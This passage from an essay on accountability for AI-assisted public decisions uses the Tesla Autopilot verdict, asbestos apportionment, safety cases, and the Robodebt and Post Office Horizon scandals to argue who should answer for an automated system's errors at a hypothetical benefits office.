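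In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided the blame between a driver and the carmaker. In 2019, the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot when he bent down to find the phone he had dropped. His car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal.

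The driver's distraction resembles Vasquez's in Tempe, but this jury also held the manufacturer responsible. The two outcomes are compatible because prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while an injured person has to show only that her claim is more likely than not to be true. A civil court can also divide responsibility.

### Does more human involvement hide who was at fault?

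Chiodo and colleagues recommend close human involvement but accept that it makes errors harder to trace, a trade-off they call unavoidable. When a person only accepts or rejects the final output, her part is easy to identify.

Their formal argument concerns prediction. If the program can ask the loan officer any number of questions, nobody can list all the possible paths in advance. But a court looks back at only one path, which the bank can record. Suppose the officer gave 20 yes-or-no answers before the program recommended refusing a loan. An expert could change one answer at a time and rerun the program 20 times. If changing the officer's answer about the postcode turned the refusal into an offer, the expert would have found a decisive step.

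This method has two weaknesses. If either of two wrong answers was enough to cause the refusal, correcting them one at a time will not change the result, and both will look harmless. A changed answer might also lead the program to ask new questions, and the expert would have to guess how the officer would have answered them. This second problem is why Chiodo and colleagues warn that logs may not be enough. Their warning is convincing for long, open-ended exchanges, especially if the provider has since changed the model. For short exchanges with good records, the trade-off seems avoidable.

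A simple set-up can also make it easy to assign blame, but people may still assign it badly. In the Uber crash, the monitoring task was trivial, and investigators could reconstruct what happened to within hundredths of a second. People still disputed how much responsibility belonged to the person who looked away and how much to the company that had left her alone in the car.

### Sharing liability as in asbestos cases

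When nobody can separate the causes, Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from *Barker v Corus* (2006), a later asbestos case in which the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had created. An employer that accounted for 30% of a worker's exposure would pay 30% of the damages, even though its asbestos might not have caused the disease.

But if one of the employers has gone bankrupt, the victim bears that employer's share of the loss. Parliament objected and reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now claim the full amount from any responsible employer, which must then recover the others' shares. That arrangement would also suit people harmed by AI, because a hospital is better placed than a patient to pursue a software company.

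Whichever party pays first, a court still needs a way to divide liability between the provider and the deployer. In asbestos cases, it can use the time a worker spent at each workplace, but there is no such natural unit for comparing a provider's faulty model with a deployer's impossible caseload. The safeguards' error figures could provide one.

Suppose the benefits office's provider promised that its system would produce at most 300 wrong labels a month, and the office promised that its caseworkers would catch 60% of them. That would leave at most 120 wrong decisions a month. But the system produces 500 wrong labels, and the office gives its caseworkers so many claims that they catch only 20%. This leaves 400 wrong decisions, 280 more than the two promises allowed.

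| | Wrong labels | Share caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their promises | 300 | 60% | 120 |
| Only the provider fails | 500 | 60% | 200 |
| Only the office fails | 300 | 20% | 240 |
| Both fail | 500 | 20% | 400 |

The provider's failure alone would add 80 wrong decisions, and the office's alone would add 120. Together they add 280, so the other 80 arise only because both failed. If the provider and the office split responsibility for those 80 equally, the provider is responsible for 120 of the extra wrong decisions (about 43%) and the office for 160 (about 57%). The game-theory rule behind SHAP gives the same split.

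The caseworkers bear no share of the liability if they did what a reasonable person could with that caseload. A caseworker who signed claims without paying attention would deserve a share. By the same calculation, the system would still have failed 120 people a month even if everyone had kept their promises, and none of those people could prove that anyone had been careless.

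## How can accountability reach those who proposed the system?

The provider, the director and the minister proposed the system, and they, not the caseworkers, chose to accept the 120 wrong decisions a month that remain at the benefits office even if everyone keeps their promises.

The argument for holding these proponents accountable is that they decide whether to use the system and how many claims each caseworker gets. They also benefit if it works, because 20 caseworkers can then do what would take about 47 without the AI. And they can find out how often it fails by paying for seeded errors and blind re-review, which no caseworker can arrange alone. Their duty has to cover what they could have found out as well as what they knew, because otherwise a director would be safest not measuring how often the system fails.

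People can be answerable for what they did without deserving punishment. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues treat people as answerable if others can fairly ask them to justify their actions. Whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give. A director who can show her tests and staffing calculations may have a good answer, even though the office still owes money to the person it wrongly refused.

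### Evidence first, then approval

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of those seven defines "meaningful" precisely, and none of the 41 requires anyone to test how well people work with the algorithm before an agency starts using it.

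Green's main complaint is that these policies let agencies and vendors promote an algorithm's benefits while avoiding responsibility for its failures. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. After Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial-recognition system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective did skip obvious steps, but the chief knew the error rate and could have banned line-ups based only on a match.

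Green proposes a remedy in two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human review. Some uses would be off limits whatever the evidence, including, in Green's view, police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency could depend mostly on the algorithm if it is reliable and the decision needs little individual judgement. People should decide alone if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of judgement. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only where research shows that it improves their decisions. The agency would run experiments to test this, ideally with laypeople first and then with staff like its own, and keep monitoring after launch.

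The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology. City departments can't use it until the council has discussed their report in public and voted.

Green found these policies through searches and the literature, and ten of them concern a few controversial American risk-assessment tools, so his counts describe the policies he collected, not the world's laws. He is also more pessimistic about reviewers than the evidence warrants, since the call workers in Allegheny County and the radiologists in MASAI did fairly well. His pessimism barely weakens the case for his remedy, because a hospital with MASAI's results could easily pass the first stage, while the benefits office would have to run a trial before it bought anything. The approval stage looks weaker, because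 a council can judge only what the agency chooses to show it.

### A name on the safety case

In industries such as nuclear power, an organisation that wants to run a dangerous system often has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Ryan and colleagues explain that a safety case starts with a broad claim, breaks it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each one. A regulator or independent assessor reviews the safety case. After an accident, lawyers can use it to work out who had committed to do what.

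The benefits office might claim that it wrongly refuses no more than 80 eligible people a month. That would depend on three narrower claims:

- The AI labels no more than 200 eligible claims "refuse", according to tests on held-out claims.
- Caseworkers with 500 claims a month override at least 60% of those labels, according to seeded errors.
- The office repeats both tests whenever the law or the software changes, according to dated reports.

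The director signs the document as its named owner. If she later raises the caseload to 700, the evidence for the 60% figure no longer applies, and she has to test again or withdraw the claim. The owner needs control over the budget and the caseload, and the power to turn the system off. If the office instead names a junior compliance manager who lacks that control, the manager becomes another moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent.

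Standards for health software in England already work roughly like this. The manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the software must each appoint a clinical safety officer and prepare a safety case.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, partly because everyone assumed that a plane with such a long record must be safe. AI makes it harder to tell a diligent owner from one who has merely filled in the form because, as Ryan and colleagues point out, engineers haven't agreed on good practice for machine learning, despite more than 400 standards.

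Ryan and colleagues propose adding responsibility diagrams to the safety case. Each link in a diagram has the form "this actor is responsible, in this sense, for this decision, action or omission". Being responsible can mean having the task, causing the result, being legally liable, or being morally answerable. An AI system can appear only as a cause, because it can't justify itself to anyone.

In a diagram of the benefits office, one link would run from the director to the caseload she sets, and another from the AI to a wrong label. Someone drawing it might notice that nobody has the task of retesting the system after a change in the law. Ryan and colleagues use the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as one of their examples. If Uber had drawn such a diagram beforehand, it might have noticed that nobody had the job of routinely watching the recordings of its operators. The method is still a proposal,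 and its inventors acknowledge that nobody can draw every decision that affects safety.

### Personal duties in finance

British financial regulation assigns duties to individual executives. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, provided it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

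An IT failure at the bank TSB led to one such penalty. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' records to a new platform, and many customers couldn't get into their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million.

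The test of reasonable steps would suit a benefits office well. Under it, the director would answer for how she handled the risks in her own area, not for every error, and nobody would have to prove that she lied or meant harm. But financial firms have a regulator with the staff and power to ask what managers did. A government department would need an equivalent that doesn't report to the minister who announced the scheme.

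### Who has to prove it, and who pays

Green wants agencies to prove that human review works before they rely on it. Article 82 of the GDPR also reverses the burden of proof, but after harm has occurred. Someone who shows that an organisation broke the regulation and that this harmed her doesn't have to show carelessness. The organisation must prove that it wasn't responsible. The article covers distress and financial loss, so it could help a wrongly refused claimant whom product liability law would leave out. But a wrong refusal isn't automatically a breach, so she would still have to prove one.

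Liability without fault goes further, because the responsible party pays even if it did everything properly. Britain chose a version of this for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't need to understand the software, and can then pursue the manufacturer. A 2024 law protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a government-authorised company responsible for keeping it safe.

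Whether having to pay compensation changes a proponent's behaviour depends on how many victims claim. Suppose another caseworker would cost the office €4,000 a month and prevent ten wrongful refusals, each costing a claimant €2,000. If the office has to compensate every victim, hiring her saves it €20,000 in compensation, so it gains by hiring her. If only 18% of victims claim, which was the appeal rate for the nursing-facility denials, the office expects to save only €3,600, which is less than she costs. The office should therefore pay automatically whenever an appeal or re-review reveals a wrongful refusal, and reopen similar cases without waiting for a claim.

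Compulsory insurance, which drivers and most British employers already have to carry, ensures that there is money to pay claims. The premium can also show a director what her choices are likely to cost before anyone sues. If an insurer expects to pay €2,000 for each of 80 wrongful refusals a month, it will charge at least €160,000 a month, and it may offer a discount for testing reviewers with seeded errors or lowering their caseload. However, AI errors come in batches. A single faulty update could affect every office using the same system in the same week, and insurers have little past data for pricing that risk. Governments also often cover their own losses, so an insurance requirement for companies might not apply to a benefits office.

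### Humans outside the loop

Companies that create AI can use contracts to avoid much of this accountability. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) describes how they cap their liability, disclaim warranties and make customers cover the companies' losses. Some terms now require users to supervise an AI that they can't understand. If something goes wrong, the company can point to the user's failure to supervise it, both under the contract and in court. In Tschider's view, a human may therefore be in the loop to improve the system, to catch its errors, or to protect its creators from legal liability.

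She wants to move liability to the people outside the loop, meaning those who select the data and design, train, test and later manage the system. Her proposed statute would set duties for this work, have a regulator enforce them, and let injured people sue. The proposal is attractive because the people who build and manage a system can make it safer for everyone, while a reviewer can at best correct one case at a time.

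Her emphasis on the companies that create AI is too narrow for decision support. The director, rather than the provider, gave each caseworker 500 claims a month, and the director is also outside the loop.

Some legal systems already limit how far a contract can exclude liability. In Britain, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and many other exclusions have to be reasonable. Under a similar rule for AI, a contract term could be unenforceable if it relies on a reviewer to catch errors that the provider knows reviewers usually miss. The provider and the office could still agree how to divide the damages, provided the claimant can recover the whole amount from either.

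### Robodebt

Two older systems show how far accountability travels in practice. Neither used AI, and both did enormous harm.

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a simple calculation to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme, known as Robodebt, took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while claiming. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her average income was A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she had truthfully reported nothing. She then had to find old payslips to disprove it, or repay money she didn't owe. Under the previous system, officials investigated such discrepancies themselves before demanding repayment.

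Scott Morrison, later prime minister, initiated the scheme as social services minister, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026). It was expected to save more than A$1 billion. In 2014, the social services department's own lawyers advised that spreading income in this way might not be consistent with the law. Cabinet still approved the scheme the next year, on papers that indicated no legal change was needed. In 2017, a tribunal member found several of the debts unlawful, but the government neither appealed nor stopped. It abandoned the method only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

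By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A 2021 settlement confirmed refunds and cancelled debts, and added A$112 million in compensation, about A$260 per person. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay A$475 million more.

Sanctions for individuals have been much lighter. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it had little power over those who had already left. A royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate but began investigating in April 2025, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026).

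The NACC (2026) published its report on 11 March 2026 and found that two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to the NACC's *Media Releases*, Mark Withnell intentionally misled social services officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison. The welfare council ACOSS (2026) called the findings devastating for victims because the NACC would not refer anyone for prosecution. No prosecution had followed by July 2026, according to On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*.

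The NACC investigates corruption, which doesn't include carelessness. An official who lies about legal advice may be corrupt, but a minister who never asks to see it may not be. The royal commission made a similar criticism of Morrison, finding that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't make an obvious inquiry. He disputes this. Under a duty to take reasonable steps, like the one in finance, the central question would have been whether he made the inquiries he should have.

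### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office, which the British government owns, began introducing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran, in its branches. When Horizon wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that the self-employed subpostmasters who ran most of the branches repay it. Prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, of whom all but 50 to 60 were convicted and about 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

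Subpostmasters complained about Horizon for years, and Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, so the warnings were hard to miss. Williams concluded that senior and junior Post Office staff knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, as Payne (2025) reports in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Some Fujitsu employees also knew of bugs. The Post Office still spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

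The subpostmasters eventually won, and by 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. Some subpostmasters who were never convicted have had their claims rejected for lack of evidence, so they are again struggling to prove how a faulty system harmed them many years ago. The government has promised independent reviews for them and for people who now think the fixed sum they accepted was too low.

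Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, blames the slow and adversarial claims process largely on the Post Office's approach. The Post Office ran part of the process itself, so the organisation that had refused to believe subpostmasters was able to doubt them again.

Taxpayers have paid for nearly all of this. In June 2026, a parliamentary committee was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately" (Morning Star, *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). By mid-2025, the police were investigating more than 45 people, seven of them as main suspects (NZ Herald, *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*). Their investigation was still open a year later. The Post Office's former top lawyer faces disciplinary proceedings, but only for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry.

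Williams did not address individual fault in his first volume, published in July 2025. The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame* reports that Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, had told him she was "too trusting".

### What would have made a difference?

Better explanations would have done little to stop Robodebt, because the formula fits on one line and someone without specialist training could have found the flaw. Cabinet approved the scheme, but the papers it received were misleading. Green's second stage would have failed in the same way if the public had received the same papers. It would have worked only if the department had also been required to publish the legal advice.

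The burden of proof seems to have mattered most. In both scandals, the accused had to disprove a computer's figures without access to the evidence. Australians needed payslips from years before, and subpostmasters needed records that Fujitsu held. English law made this worse in 1999, when Parliament repealed a rule that required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly. Courts then presumed that the computer had worked unless the defence could raise doubts. If the Post Office had needed to prove each loss with evidence other than Horizon's own output, many cases would have failed at the start.

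A signed safety case would have made responsibility easier to trace. The Horizon inquiry heard 298 witnesses and went through nearly 2.3 million pages, largely to establish who knew what and when. If an owner had been required to keep a list of known bugs and sign each year that none of them could create a false shortfall, the inquiry would have had much less to search. The owner might still have lied, just as Withnell misled colleagues whose job included checking the proposal. But it is easier to prove that someone signed a false statement than that they failed to mention something in a meeting.

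Making the organisation pay did the least to hold individuals accountable. Both governments paid out huge sums, mostly long after the people responsible had changed jobs. Victims should still be compensated, because they need the money whoever provides it, but compensation is a poor way to influence a minister who will be in another department by the time it is paid. People in public bodies therefore need personal duties as well, with sanctions that still apply after they resign.

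### Useful tools, hindsight and careless staff

The most serious objection is that these rules would deter organisations from using tools that help people. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refused 300 people a month before it had the AI and wrongly refuses 200 with it. If it owes €2,000 for each AI error and nothing for a human one, its bill rises from nothing to €400,000 a month when it buys the better system. If it owes the same for both, its bill falls from €600,000 to €400,000. Organisations should therefore be liable for wrong decisions, whoever or whatever caused them. Personal duties need the same balance, so a hospital director who turns down a system with MASAI's results should have to record her reasons, because patients can also die when a hospital is too cautious.

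Hindsight is a problem for any tribunal that knows the outcome, because taking even a one-in-a-thousand risk looks reckless after the harm has happened. Dated records are the best protection, since they let a tribunal judge the director on the test results she had when she signed and on whether she followed the suspension triggers she had set in advance. Hindsight is a weak defence for those responsible for Robodebt and Horizon, because people gave specific warnings at the time.

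The political scientist Dennis Thompson called another difficulty the "problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that nobody seems responsible for the result. In a benefits scheme, these people could include the engineers who trained the model, the consultants who recommended it and three successive directors. Assigning each task to one person beforehand removes some of the confusion.

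None of this excuses a careless caseworker, but the office should compare her with colleagues who have the same workload. If they catch about 24 of 40 seeded errors and she catches five, she probably isn't reading the files. If everyone catches five, the office should instead question whoever set the caseload. Ryan and colleagues also favour a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear of blame, because a caseworker who expects to be punished for admitting a missed error will keep quiet about the next one.

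### Who answers at the benefits office

The office could settle most of this before it switches the system on, and the table shows one way to do so. When a failure has more than one cause, each party answers for its own part.

| What went wrong | Who should answer | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The scheme had no legal basis | The minister, and any official who withheld or misstated the advice | The full legal advice and the signed submission |
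| The system produced more wrong labels than promised | The provider | Blind re-review results and the figure in the contract |
| The system labelled foster carers' claims, which nobody had tested | The provider if it claimed to cover them, otherwise the director | Test reports and the list of excluded claims |
| Caseworkers had too little time to check | The director | Caseload and staffing logs, with seeded-error results |
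| The law changed and nobody retested the system | The director, as owner of the safety case | Dates of the change, the last test and the next one |
| Monitoring showed a fault but the labels stayed on | Whoever had the power to switch them off | Time-stamped warnings and the reply to each |
| A caseworker had time to open the file and didn't | The caseworker | File-access log, her workload that day and her colleagues' results |
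| Everyone kept their promises and an eligible person still got a refusal | The office, which pays without proof of fault | The appeal or re-review decision |
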